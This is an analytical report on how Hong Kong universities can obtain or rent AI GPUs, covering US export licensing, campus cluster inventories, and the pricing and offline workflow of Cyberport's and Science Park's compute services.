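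The university also has a better chance of getting H200s for use in Hong Kong than in Japan, even though Japan is a US ally. If it wanted the same California server for its own laboratory in Tokyo, BIS would presume denial, because the easier review is only for end users located in China or Macau.

The supplier then files the application, but the university has to provide much of the content: who will use the server, how it will screen them, who can log in from outside and how it will guard the room. Mainland co-authors with accounts on the machine are the obvious difficulty. The rule doesn't forbid them, but none of them may belong to a listed institution or count as a military user, and the university must name them in advance if it runs the machine as a shared service.

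BIS and other departments, normally Defense, State and Energy, review the application and can refuse it even if every certificate is in order. If they approve it, the laboratory tests samples from the shipment and the supplier files the results, after which the server can be exported.

Meeting these requirements takes roughly the same effort for eight chips as for 80,000. BIS expected the policy to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, which suggests that it expected sales to a few very large buyers and not to many university departments. A supplier has little reason to do the work for one server, particularly if the chips count against a cap that it could use for a bigger customer. Several universities might do better with a joint order, although the rule does not specifically provide for one.

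### The Entity List and the Unverified List

The purchase above works only if the university is on neither the BIS Entity List nor the BIS Unverified List. For an organization on the Entity List, BIS normally refuses a license even for chips that other Hong Kong organizations could get. The Unverified List is less restrictive and covers organizations whose identity or use of goods BIS could not confirm in a check. Suppliers cannot use license exceptions to sell to these organizations, and must get a signed statement from the buyer before sending goods that need no license. A university on the Unverified List could therefore still buy an RTX 5880 if it signed the statement, but it could not buy an RTX 4090 under the notification procedure.

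BIS amends both lists many times a year, so a supplier should check the status of any of the eight universities on the day of the sale, using the US government's free Consolidated Screening List. The search should cover institutes, laboratories and addresses as well as the university's main name, because BIS sometimes lists only part of an institution. The supplier should also check the university's partners. CUHK, for example, has run a joint laboratory with the AI company SenseTime, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2019. That does not put CUHK on the list, but SenseTime's staff could not use H200s that CUHK received under the January rule.

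Listing a university can fail to keep restricted chips out of its hands, as happened with Northwestern Polytechnical University in the mainland city of Xi'an. BIS listed the university in 2001 over missile work and tightened the terms in 2019. In October 2026, its management school bought two H200s from a local technology company for 874,700 yuan, according to a procurement record found by Reuters. The university also rented servers with H200s, A100s and A800s from Chinese suppliers. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year and found that other mainland universities and institutes had also bought or rented restricted chips through domestic suppliers.

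A Hong Kong university could presumably find such a seller as well, but without a license the transfer would break the EAR. The regulations also forbid buying or using an item while knowing that an earlier sale broke the rules, so the university could be in breach along with the dealer. It would probably also overpay. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, puts the mainland price of a server with eight H200s at more than 6 million yuan in late October, about three times the price a year before.

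### Who has received licenses

BIS normally keeps license applications confidential, but on November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of chip licenses for China. They show approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had sought, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. The committee also drew attention to Baidu and BYD. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

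No license for a Hong Kong university is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) cover only December 2025 to May 2026, and a license for a single server would attract little attention beside Tencent's. The approvals show that BIS grants licenses under the new policy in large numbers, and to companies that another part of the US government regards with suspicion, but they are little guide to a university's chances. Officials might consider a civilian university with a small order safer, or they might equally reject it because it cannot meet conditions that a large company's compliance department handles routinely.

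### The chips stored in Hong Kong

The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", and what happened next depended largely on Beijing. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips where they can, especially for running models. In July 2026 officials told leading AI companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the summer. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, which may be up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland.

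In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. They are H200s, the model a university would apply for. The number is consistent with the approvals, but Reuters does not say who owns the chips or which licenses they came in under.

Licensed buyers of H200s seem to be free to use them in Hong Kong. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, says that Chinese regulators told the companies they could take H200s to Hong Kong and run them there, and that the US licenses allow it. Beijing's import limits stop at the mainland's customs border, so they should not prevent a Hong Kong university from bringing in chips. The companies are held back by Hong Kong's shortage of suitable data centers and of electricity to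 run them.

A university is in a different legal position from those buyers. A BIS license covers only the end users it names, and selling chips stored in Hong Kong to anyone else there would be an in-country transfer, for which BIS presumes denial. Under the wording of the January rule, Nvidia would have a better chance of supplying a university a few miles from the warehouse if it flew the chips back to the United States, had them tested and exported them again. BIS has given no reason for this difference. It would make more sense as a way to keep every shipment within reach of US inspectors, who cannot reach chips already in a Hong Kong warehouse.

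## What GPUs do Hong Kong universities own?

The most powerful GPUs that any Hong Kong university lists on its public computing pages are the 440 H800s in HKUST's SuperPOD cluster. None of the six universities in the table below lists an H100, H200 or B200 in a central cluster. Apart from the SuperPOD, their shared machines mostly contain workstation cards, cheaper data-center cards and GPUs that are six to ten years old.

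Universities seldom publish purchase dates, so most dates in the table show when a system opened to users.

| University and system | GPUs | Date | Who may use it, and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKUST SuperPOD | 440 H800 | In use by January 2024 | Faculty projects; price list not public |
| HKUST HPC4 | 60 A30, 20 L20, 12 RTX 4090D, 48 RTX 5880 | October 2024; RTX 5880s in August 2025 | Faculty projects; paid since March 2025 |
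| HKU HPC2021 | 100 L40S, 40 V100, 28 L40, 1 L20 | 2021, by its name; L40S cards later | GPU jobs need special approval |
| HKU AI-Research | 8 A100 | Not given | Two GPUs per job |
| HKU computing school | 100 GTX 1080 Ti, 100 RTX 2080 Ti | Not given | HKD 8 per GPU-hour in about 2021 |
| CUHK Central Cluster | 12 V100, 2 P100 | Not given | Subscription by project leaders |
| CityUHK Burgundy | 48 A100, 52 V100, some A40 | September 2020, with later additions | Staff and research students; no price given |
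| PolyU Lovelace-2024 | 222 L40S and RTX 6000 Ada | 2024 | HKD 3,000 or 6,000 per card per quarter |
| PolyU Inspur-2018 | P100, number not given | 2018, by its name | HKD 1,500 per quarter |
| HKBU Sciblade | None listed | 2009 | Not given |

The published numbers add up to almost 1,300 GPUs. The H800s account for roughly 70 percent of the total TPP, so most of the computing power is in one machine at one university. That machine is small by commercial standards. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer of 2026.

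### The SuperPOD

HKUST lists 55 nodes with eight H800s each. Each GPU has 80 GB of memory, for a total of 640 GB per node and about 35,000 GB across the cluster. Each GPU also has its own network connection of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, to other nodes, compared with 400 GB/s between H800s in the same node. Nvidia slowed only the links inside the node, so the network between nodes is as fast as in its equivalent H100 systems.

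HKUST does not say when it bought the machine, but its *SuperPOD Announcements and Training* shows that researchers had their first briefing on January 11, 2024. Unless the supplier had a license, HKUST probably received its GPUs between the spring and autumn of 2023, while the H800 was still on sale.

In 2024, HKUST ran the cluster as a free trial, then moved it back to campus in October. Service resumed on October 31, but HKUST announced a shutdown the next day because of a fire alarm, and another on November 25 because of air-cooling problems.

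HKUST ended the free trial and began charging on August 16, 2024 (HKUST, 2024). Only people with an HKUST login can see the price list. For comparison, one H800 at Hong Kong's Science Park has a list price of HKD 14,400 (about US$1,850) a month, according to PolyU's *AI Subsidy Scheme provided by Cyberport and Science Park*.

HKUST's researchers pay less than its full rate. From February to July 2025, the university covered up to 70 percent of usage charges, or up to 80 percent for project leaders who committed to using dedicated GPUs for a period (HKUST, 2025). It has extended the subsidy until December 31, 2026, but has not publicly stated the current rate (HKUST, 2026). Researchers pay the rest from their project budgets, so a lab with few grants may run out of money before it reaches its GPU limit.

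### What one lab gets from 440 GPUs

Only faculty members can apply for a SuperPOD account, and students work under their supervisor's project. During the trial, HKUST gave each project eight GPUs by default, according to an early version of its *Slurm Partition and Resource Quota* (Slurm is the software that assigns jobs to nodes). The same document lists 52 nodes for projects, two for individual students and one for testing code.

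The limits are now much higher. HKUST's current *Slurm Partition and Resource Quota* allows each account up to 96 GPUs (12 nodes) and each job up to three days. A user can have up to eight jobs running and ten in total, including queued jobs. A job that used all 96 GPUs for three days would use 96 × 72 = 6,912 GPU-hours. Training that takes a week has to save its progress and rejoin the queue at least twice.

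At most four accounts could use their full limit of 96 GPUs at the same time, which would leave 56 of HKUST's 440 GPUs for everyone else. Fewer are open to all users because HKUST reserves some nodes, although it does not publish how many. In April 2024, HKUST responded to rising demand by creating a priority queue for projects chosen by the Provost's office (HKUST, 2024).

Other users can run jobs on idle reserved nodes, but they may lose the nodes at short notice. Under HKUST's *Pre-emptable Queue and Partition Changes* (2025), which introduced this arrangement, a job was protected for only its first 15 minutes. After that, HKUST could cancel it without warning if the holder of the reservation wanted the node back. Since January 2026 the protected period has been an hour. This suits short tests of a model, and longer jobs if the lab saves their progress often enough to resume them.

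HKUST says the scheduler ranks jobs for the remaining nodes by how long they have waited, how many GPUs they request and how much their account has already used. Large jobs rank higher because enough nodes might otherwise never be free at once. Jobs from labs that have used less than their share also rank higher, so a lab that runs many one-GPU experiments may still get priority if it has used little of its share.

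HKUST does not publish waiting times or the number of active projects, but in December 2025 it cited "continued high utilization" as the reason for changing the rules (HKUST 2025). If 50 labs shared all the GPUs equally, each would have fewer than nine, about one node. The limit of 96 is therefore a better guide to the largest experiment a lab can attempt than to what it can use from week to week.

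### HPC4

HKUST also has a general scientific cluster, HPC4, for work that does not need the SuperPOD. It opened in October 2024 and has 140 GPUs of four kinds, according to HKUST:

| GPU | Nodes | GPUs per node | Total | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A30 | 15 | 4 | 60 | 24 GB |
| L20 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 48 GB |
| RTX 4090D | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 GB |
| RTX 5880 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 48 GB |

HKUST announced its newest addition, the RTX 5880s, in *New Nvidia RTX5880 GPU Nodes Now Available in HPC4 Cluster* (2025). HKUST's *Slurm Partitions, QoS and Resource Limits* allows each user 12 of them, eight L20s or 16 A30s for up to 72 hours. Twelve RTX 5880s have 576 GB of memory in total, nearly as much as a SuperPOD node, but the links between them are much slower. They are better for running several mid-sized models at once than for training one large model.

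HKUST began charging for HPC4 in March 2025 and at first paid 40 percent of the cost (HKUST, *Commencement of HPC4 Charging & System Suspension on 1 March 2025*, 2025). It raised its share to 70 percent for the first half of 2026 to encourage more researchers to use the cluster (HKUST, 2025). In the month it announced that increase, HKUST cited heavy use as its reason for changing the SuperPOD's rules. This suggests that HKUST is mainly short of H800s, not of GPUs in general.

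### HKU and CUHK

HKU's computing school has some of the oldest GPUs in the inventory. HKU's *Computing Facilities* describes two "farms", one with 100 GTX 1080 Ti cards and the other with 100 RTX 2080 Ti cards. These are gaming cards that Nvidia released in 2017 and 2018, with 11 GB of memory each. The peak speeds HKU lists for the farms, 35.5 and 42.0 trillion operations per second, match the cards' combined speed in 64-bit arithmetic. The cards are many times faster at the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

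The school charged HKD 8 (about US$1) an hour for a GPU, according to HKU's *Major Facilities Charges and Payment*. That page also offers free credit that expired in August 2021, so the price may have changed. The description of the farms is newer, since it mentions the school's founding in July 2024, but it lists no later GPUs.

HKU has added better GPUs to its central clusters. HKU's *HPC2021 System* lists 100 L40S cards with 48 GB each and 40 older V100s. HKU describes a separate system, AI-Research, as a single Nvidia server with eight 40 GB A100s. The L40S cards alone have more than twice the combined memory of the two farms.

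A lab can use only a small part of HKU's GPUs at a time. A GPU job on HPC2021 needs special approval and can use at most four GPUs in one node, for up to a week. Four L40S cards have 192 GB of memory, compared with 7,680 GB for 96 H800s at HKUST. On AI-Research, the limit is two A100s for four days. These limits rule out large training runs, even for researchers willing to wait.

CUHK's central cluster is smaller. The university lists 14 GPUs, with three V100s in each of four nodes and two P100s, a model from 2016, in a fifth. A project leader has to subscribe to use them. The nodes run CentOS 7, an operating system that has not been maintained since June 2024, so either the cluster or its description is out of date. A university of CUHK's size almost certainly has more GPUs, but they would be in departments and labs.

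### CityUHK, PolyU and HKBU

CityUHK's Burgundy cluster has grown since it opened in September 2020. In April 2022, *City University of Hong Kong Advances Scientific Research*, by the cluster's builder, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, gave the total as 56 V100s and eight 80 GB A100s. By August 2024, CityUHK (2024) listed 48 A100s and 52 V100s. CityUHK's *Centralised High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2024) also mentions A40s but doesn't give a number.

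Teaching staff, research staff and research students can apply for an account. Storage may be the first obstacle. CityUHK gives the default limit for temporary working files as 500 MB, but a model with one billion parameters takes about 2,000 MB at 16 bits per parameter. Unless the 500 MB figure is a misprint, anyone working with language models has to request more space.

PolyU's Lovelace-2024 cluster has the second-highest published GPU count in the table, after the SuperPOD. PolyU's *Lovelace-2024 GVM Service L40S/6000Ada* lists 222 L40S and RTX 6000 Ada cards, each with 48 GB of memory. PolyU rents them out by the quarter as virtual machines with up to eight cards. A lab has sole use of its cards for the quarter, so it does not have to queue for every job, but it pays even when the cards are idle.

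The same page prices one card at HKD 6,000 (about US$770) and eight at HKD 48,000. PolyU's *Subscription Plan* gives the same price for one card, but its *University Centre for AI Computing (UCAIC)*, on the payment site, lists a card at HKD 3,000. Even at the higher price, a card in constant use costs less than HKD 3 an hour. PolyU also gives each eligible project leader HKD 5,000 a year towards the cost, and new assistant professors get free access for their first year.

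Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU) does not appear to publish a list of its GPUs. The cluster it describes, Sciblade, has 2,048 processor cores and was Hong Kong's most powerful academic supercomputer in June 2009. Its peak speed of about 22 trillion 64-bit operations per second is lower than a single H100's. HKBU researchers who publish on language models must get their computing power elsewhere, perhaps from lab servers or collaborators.

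### Servers that labs buy themselves

Besides central clusters, the universities own servers that researchers buy with grants. PolyU documents these most clearly. Since 2023 its computing center has housed servers for several departments, and PolyU's *Rackmount Server Hosting Service (Free of Charge)* lists Nvidia GPUs from the Ampere, Lovelace, Hopper and Blackwell generations among them. Public research grants pay for eligible machines, which the departments continue to own. PolyU encourages but does not require owners to let colleagues use idle machines.

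The generation names do not identify the exact chips. Hopper includes the H100, but also the H800 and the H20, which suppliers could for a time sell to Hong Kong without a license. The Blackwell cards plug into ordinary servers, but cards of that kind include both workstation cards and more tightly controlled models. PolyU gives no numbers for any of them.

Researchers, departments and faculties at HKU can place their own nodes in HPC2021. These nodes hold 28 L40s and one L20. Other people can use them, but HKU stops their jobs and returns those jobs to the queue if an owner's job has been waiting for an hour. In HKU's *High-Performance Computing Cluster* (2026), the geography department announced its own cluster of 28 GPUs without naming the model. These may be the 28 L40s in HPC2021, since HKU's label for those nodes seems to refer to the Faculty of Social Sciences, which includes geography.

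HKUST is stricter about sharing. It says its data center has room only for machines whose owners let them join the shared cluster. HKUST's *Cluster Resource Limits* describes an older example, X-GPU, which came from a joint research project and has 30 nodes with RTX 2080 Ti cards and eight with RTX 6000 cards. The project's members have priority, and others can use only what is idle.

These servers vary, even within CUHK. Its *GCNI Computing Core Facility* lists a node with eight RTX 6000 cards at one research center, and its *GPU and HPC servers* lists a mathematics department machine with four GTX 1080 Ti cards. Servers kept in a lab's own room may not appear on any public page, so the inventory understates what the universities own, probably most at CUHK and HKBU.

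### Do the purchases follow the chip rules?

The effect of the rules is clearest at HKUST. It seems to have bought 440 H800s, which Nvidia made to fit the October 2022 limits, before BIS stopped their sale a year later. Nvidia designed three of the four GPU models in HPC4, the L20, the RTX 4090D and the RTX 5880, to fit the limits that followed. When HKUST expanded HPC4 in August 2025, it bought 48 RTX 5880s, whose combined TPP is about 3 percent of the SuperPOD's. HKUST gives no reason for choosing them, but it could not have bought more H800s without a license.

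HPC4's A30s are data-center chips that fall under the 2023 rule because, by Nvidia's published figures, they have a TPP of about 2,640 and a performance density of about 3.2. HKUST may have bought them before the rule, or its supplier may have used a license or an exception.

CityUHK could also have received all its A100s before the first chip limits took full effect in October 2022, but with little time to spare. If it had only eight that April, the other 40 must have arrived within about six months, unless they came under a license. However, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's count of eight may include only the GPUs it supplied.

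HKU and PolyU have L40S cards, which Nvidia announced in August 2023. The L40S has a TPP of about 5,900, over the limit that BIS set two months later, so the cards would have needed a license unless they arrived before the rule took effect. Neither university says when they arrived or what authorization the suppliers had. PolyU opened its cluster in 2024, but a gap of some months between delivery and opening would be normal, so the date is not evidence that anyone broke the rules. PolyU's RTX 6000 Ada cards have a similar TPP, but as workstation cards they could still come under the notification procedure.

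Age and money better explain the rest. No US rule kept HKU's computing school from replacing its gaming cards with A100s before August 2022, or with RTX 5880s more recently. The same is true of CUHK's V100s and PolyU's P100s. The rules do make replacements less attractive, because the cards that need no license have less memory and slower links than the best data-center chips. But an RTX 5880 has more than four times the memory of a GTX 1080 Ti, so a school that still relies on the older card could lawfully buy a better one.

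The differences between universities also suggest that money and priorities affected what they bought. HKUST and CUHK faced the same US rules in 2023, when suppliers could still sell H800s freely, but only HKUST lists any. CUHK may have chosen to leave GPU purchases to its departments, and it has not published figures for those purchases.

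## What computing power can researchers rent inside Hong Kong?

Researchers in Hong Kong can rent H800s by the month from two public bodies. Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, runs the Artificial Intelligence Supercomputing Centre (AISC), the largest facility of its kind in the city. The Hong Kong Science and Technology Parks Corporation rents out the same chip at Science Park. With the usual government subsidy, an H800 costs a university about HKD 16 (US$2) an hour at the AISC, compared with HKD 20 at Science Park. But the AISC's machines have no internet access, so they are awkward to use for safety experiments that rely on a model hosted elsewhere.

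### How many GPUs the AISC has

Cyberport opened the center on December 9, 2024. It promised 1,300 petaFLOPS by the end of that month and 3,000 during 2025 in its press release for the opening, *數碼港人工智能超算中心正式投入服務* (2024). One petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. The center had reached 3,000 by January 2026, according to Cyberport's *Artificial Intelligence Supercomputing Centre* (2026). The government's Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau puts that at 60 percent of all the computing power in Hong Kong in a paper for legislators, *Work on Promoting Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem Development and the “AI for All”* (2026).

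Neither Cyberport nor the government states which kind of arithmetic these figures count. An H800 performs about 0.99 petaFLOPS in dense 16-bit arithmetic and 3.96 petaFLOPS in sparse 8-bit arithmetic, so the 3,000 petaFLOPS could mean about 3,000 cards or about 760.

The smaller number, 760 cards, is too low to account for the subsidies the government has approved. Cyberport's *AISS Technical Specifications* (2024) lists a node with eight H800s at HKD 320,000 a month, and 760 cards would make 95 nodes. If subsidized users rented all of them from the opening until the subsidy scheme ends in October 2027, about 34 months, and the government paid 90 percent of the price, the most its rules allow, the subsidies would total about HKD 930 million. By June 2026 the government had already approved nearly HKD 1.4 billion.

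The original budget points to the larger number. The Hong Kong Government's *Enhancing digital infrastructure and support to the development of the artificial intelligence* (2024) set aside HKD 2,856 million to subsidize up to 90 percent of the center's capacity for three years. At 70 percent of the list price, that pays for about 354 nodes, which implies a center of roughly 3,100 cards. Counting one petaFLOPS per H800 also seems to be local practice, since HKUST rates the 440 H800s in its SuperPOD at 448 petaFLOPS.

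It is less certain that all of the AISC's chips are H800s. When the center's capacity was still 1,300 petaFLOPS, the business magazine Asia Business Outlook reported that it ran on H800s and that Cyberport was testing Chinese GPUs before deciding what to buy next. The subsidy scheme's current terms mention only H800s. The center probably has at least 1,300 H800s, three times as many as HKUST, and computing power equal to about 3,000 H800s. Cyberport does not appear to have published how many cards it has or when it bought them.

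### Who can get the subsidy

The government launched the Artificial Intelligence Subsidy Scheme in October 2024 with HKD 3 billion. Apart from the money for computing, it put HKD 100 million into the center's security and HKD 44 million into training, promotion and attracting companies.

All eight publicly funded universities can apply, as can self-financing colleges that award degrees, public research centers, government departments, start-ups and companies in industries that the government considers strategic. Applications are open all year. Cyberport's *Artificial Intelligence Subsidy Scheme* asks for a project proposal with a timetable, a justification of the computing power requested, the team's CVs and proof that the applicant can pay its share. Cyberport checks the application, and a committee appointed by the government decides on it using four criteria:

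| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fit with Hong Kong's needs in technology and AI, including academic novelty | 25% |
| Whether the project needs the computing power it requests | 20% |
| The team's technical ability, finances and track record | 25% |
| Chance of success, expected results and social impact | 30% |

None of these excludes safety research, and a good lab could do well on novelty, publications and social impact. But the detailed criteria also include patents, products, market growth and job creation, and a study of how models fail would contribute less to those than a new medical model would.

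The subsidy is normally up to 70 percent of the list price, and up to 90 percent in exceptional cases. The government said in 2024 that it expected universities and other non-profit bodies to receive more than companies. The average has been 70 percent, according to *Supercomputing sparks AI innovation* (2026), an article from the government's news service. Most applicants therefore seem to get the normal maximum.

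At first, applicants had to rent at least one node for three months, which would cost a university HKD 288,000 after the subsidy. The minimum is now one card for three months. If Cyberport charges an eighth of the node price for a card, a university would pay HKD 36,000 after the subsidy, which a small research grant could cover.

The AISC's normal maximum is 10 nodes, or 80 GPUs, for 12 months. One account on HKUST's SuperPOD can use slightly more, 96 GPUs, but a lab at the AISC has its GPUs to itself for the whole period and does not have to queue. The university's share of the cost would be about HKD 11.5 million.

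Cyberport's *Guide and Conditions for Applicants of the Artificial Intelligence Subsidy Scheme* (2024) sets out the other terms. Users pay at least a quarter in advance and get no refund for unused time. If they use less than half of their allocation for three months in a row without a good reason, the committee can reduce or end it. These terms suit a long training run better than the usual work of a small lab, where the GPUs are busy for a week and then idle while people study the results. Users must also acknowledge the center and the scheme in their publications, so readers should be able to tell from a paper whether its authors used the AISC with a subsidy.

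### What the committee has approved

By the end of May 2026, applicants had signed agreements for 31 projects, which the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau lists by name. Universities lead 14 of them:

| University | Projects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| PolyU | 5 | Cancer (two), small models for reasoning, marketing, climate |
| HKU | 4 | Drug discovery, medical reasoning, robotics, 3D scenes |
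| CityUHK | 3 | Proteins, new materials, fossil and living ostracods |
| CUHK | 2 | Chest X-rays, environmental monitoring |

Neither HKUST nor HKBU appears as an applicant. HKUST has its own H800s, but HKBU lists no GPUs in its central cluster and would seem to have more to gain. Cyberport's *Successful Applications of the Artificial Intelligence Subsidy Scheme* (2026), a list from August, includes 30 applications, 12 of them from universities, but again none from HKUST or HKBU. It covers only applicants who agreed to disclosure.

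No project on either list has language model safety as its stated subject. The closest are HKU's work on a "reliable and interpretable" medical model and PolyU's plan for a center for safe and trustworthy geospatial AI. Cyberport does not publish rejected applications, so we cannot tell whether safety researchers were rejected or never applied. It seems more likely that they never applied, because for most of the scheme's first year the smallest subsidized allocation was large for a lab that mainly tests finished models.

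Before the center opened, a government consultant predicted that more than 90 percent of demand would come mainly from universities and research institutes, but they account for only about half of the projects. The rest belong to companies and government bodies, including the police, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the agency that manages government property. However, the number of projects may be a poor guide to who uses the most computing power. The subsidies average about HKD 45 million per project, but a 70 percent subsidy on the normal maximum of 10 nodes for a year comes to only HKD 27 million. Some applicants, whom the government has not named, must therefore have received much more than the normal maximum, which the committee can approve in special cases.

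### Is the center full?

In July 2025, users were using more than 90 percent of the computing power Cyberport had allocated, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Over 90% of Cyberport's AI supercomputing resources in use*. That figure excludes any unallocated capacity. In January 2026, the government reported that utilization had averaged nearly 80 percent since the center opened.

An average of 80 percent is high for a shared machine, and getting much closer to 100 would be hard when agreements start and end at different times. It still leaves about a fifth of the center unused, which even at the center's original size would be 260 petaFLOPS, more than half the capacity of HKUST's SuperPOD. The center should have been able to fit in a request for one node without difficulty, though perhaps not a request for ten.

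The committee does not seem to approve every application. Cyberport's head of business development told China Daily (2025) that the scheme had received more than 30 applications and approved nearly 20 by December 2025. Some of the others may still have been under review.

By June 2026, with 16 months of the scheme left, the committee had committed only about half of the computing budget, so money was not the constraint either. Time is now the bigger problem, because the scheme ends on October 6, 2027, and a 12-month project that started in December 2026 would outlast it. The government plans to review the results before deciding what comes next. Without a new subsidy, universities would pay more than three times as much.

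### What an hour costs

The table converts the published prices to a common unit, one H800 for one hour, assuming 730 hours in a month and constant use.

| Service | Published price (HKD) | Price per GPU-hour (HKD) |
|---|---|---|
| AISC, list price | 320,000 per node per month | 55 |
| AISC, 70% subsidy | 96,000 per node per month | 16 |
| AISC, 90% subsidy | 32,000 per node per month | 5.50 |
| AISC, special plan for institutions | 1,800 per eighth of a card per month | 20 |
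| Science Park, monthly | 14,400 per card per month | 20 |
| Science Park, daily | 1,440 per card per day | 60 |

The AISC's list price is nearly three times Science Park's for the same chip, so most of the subsidy just offsets the difference. A university with a 70 percent subsidy pays HKD 96,000 a month for a node, while eight cards at Science Park cost HKD 115,200. If the subsidy were below 64 percent, Science Park would be cheaper. A lab that needs one node for three months saves HKD 57,600 by applying to Cyberport, but it must write a proposal, wait for the committee and file a report at the end.

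Science Park has far fewer requirements. HKSTP's *High Performance Computing as a Service*, a brochure from November 2024, describes a service that customers can join at any time by opening an account and paying by card or bank transfer. The account requires a business registration, so a professor might have to go through the university's finance office first. Customers can rent anything from a quarter of a card to a full node. Daily rental is cheaper for up to nine days, since ten days cost as much as a month. Companies based at Science Park get a free trial and seven extra days with each monthly subscription, but university labs do not qualify for either.

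Cyberport introduced its own plan for small users in June 2025. According to PolyU, institutions can rent anything from an eighth of a GPU to a whole one for one to three months. The smallest share has 10 GB of memory, enough to run a model of about four billion parameters at 16 bits with a little room to spare. A lab might be better off using its own gaming card for a model that size.

These list prices date from 2024 and 2025, and Cyberport says it reviews its own regularly. Cyberport's *AISC Service Catalogue* (2026) adds charges for extras but no new price for a node. Each node includes 5 terabytes (TB) of fast storage and 10 TB of slower storage, which is plenty for most work with finished models. Additional fast storage costs HKD 2,500 per TB a month, and additional slower storage costs HKD 250. Technical help costs HKD 7,000 a day after the first five days, and this charge could matter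 more because the system is difficult to use.

### Working without the internet

The government wanted the AISC to be safe for sensitive data and unpublished research, and Cyberport isolated it accordingly. PolyU has tried the system and written a guide for its own researchers. It describes the following procedure:

1. The researcher logs in to a web portal from an internet address that Cyberport has registered in advance, using a password and a code from a phone.
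2. The researcher uploads code, data and models through the portal to a holding area, where antivirus software scans every file. Anyone with a file larger than 50 GB has to arrange to bring it to Cyberport in person.
3. After the scan, the researcher moves the files to the project's storage and starts the job from the portal.
4. Results leave through the portal as well.

The GPUs have no internet connection by default. Researchers cannot log in to them remotely with SSH, the standard tool for working on a distant computer, and do not have administrator rights. Programs that try to download missing components when they start will fail. Cyberport provides a shared disk of common software, but PolyU found that the most practical method was to build the software environment elsewhere, pack it into a single file and upload that. Even a small correction can mean repeating the upload. PolyU therefore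 advises researchers to finish and test their code before bringing it to the AISC, so they need another GPU for testing.

Researchers have to upload open-weight models in the same way, because the machines cannot connect to Hugging Face, the website from which most researchers download them. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 140 GB at 16 bits. Publishers usually split a model of that size into many smaller files, so each file should be below the upload limit, but a lab that compares a dozen models still has to upload a lot of data.

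The AISC's isolation causes more trouble when an experiment needs a model that runs elsewhere. Safety researchers often have an open-weight model answer thousands of questions, then use a stronger closed model to judge whether each answer is harmful. On an ordinary server, one program can generate the answers, send them over the internet to the closed model's provider and record the scores, but a program at the AISC cannot reach the provider.

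If the lab needs the scores only at the end, it can generate all the answers at the AISC, download them and have them scored from a computer on campus. Ten thousand answers of 500 words each take up only about 30 megabytes, so they are easy to transfer. This is somewhat less convenient and may take a day longer.

Splitting the work is much harder if each step depends on the previous score. This happens when a program uses the scores to choose its next question, or when a lab trains a model on the judge's ratings. A large experiment with 50 rounds would be impractical because it would need 50 transfers out through the portal and 50 back in, each with a scan, while the lab paid for idle GPUs.

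The lab could instead run an open-weight judge on the AISC's GPUs. The lab could call it in a loop and pay nothing per question, but a large judge may need a whole node, and its scores may differ from those of the closed model that other researchers used. The lab would then have to check a sample of scores against the closed model or human ratings before comparing its results with theirs.

Researchers could also ask Cyberport's AISC staff to open access to individual websites, which they can do if a user gives a good reason, with a limit of 20 GB on total data transferred. The staff never allow social media, file-sharing or messaging sites, but PolyU's list of forbidden categories doesn't include model providers. However, PolyU tells its researchers that they cannot use cloud services while a job is running, so they should get an answer from Cyberport before they pay a provider. The provider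 would also have to accept customers in Hong Kong, and many do not.

Cyberport may have eased restrictions on the system since PolyU wrote its guide. The 2026 catalogue includes virtual machines and public internet addresses, but does not specify whether either can connect to the GPUs.

Science Park has none of these difficulties. Its customers can log in with SSH and move data over the internet, so the program that calls an outside judge should run there much as it would on campus. For this kind of experiment, Science Park is worth the extra HKD 4 per GPU-hour. The AISC is better for long jobs that need no outside services, such as fine-tuning a large model on data the lab already has. Its isolation could also help in tests of AI agents that should not be able to reach the internet.

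### Can Chinese-made chips fill the gap?

Both services depend on the H800, which suppliers have not been able to sell freely in Hong Kong since October 2023. To grow, they need either US-licensed chips or Chinese ones, and the plans announced so far favour Chinese ones.

Cyberport tested GPUs from four Chinese makers at its AI laboratory, according to Asia Business Outlook, which also reports a computing target of 15,000 petaFLOPS by 2030. The magazine argues that Chinese GPUs are now good enough that cost matters more than performance. Its main example is a flood-defense simulation, which is weak evidence of how the GPUs perform on language models. Cyberport has not publicly confirmed buying any of the GPUs.

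In June 2026, Hong Kong Science Park agreed with SenseTime, the Hong Kong AI company on the US Entity List, to build a data center with Chinese-made chips. Jiang (2026) reported in *Hong Kong Science Park, SenseTime partner to build home-grown AI data centre* that the plan has three stages and a target of 40,000 petaFLOPS by 2030. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the first stage is planned for the end of 2026 and the second for 2028. The target is ambitious for Hong Kong, but SenseTime already operates a center of about that size in Shanghai.

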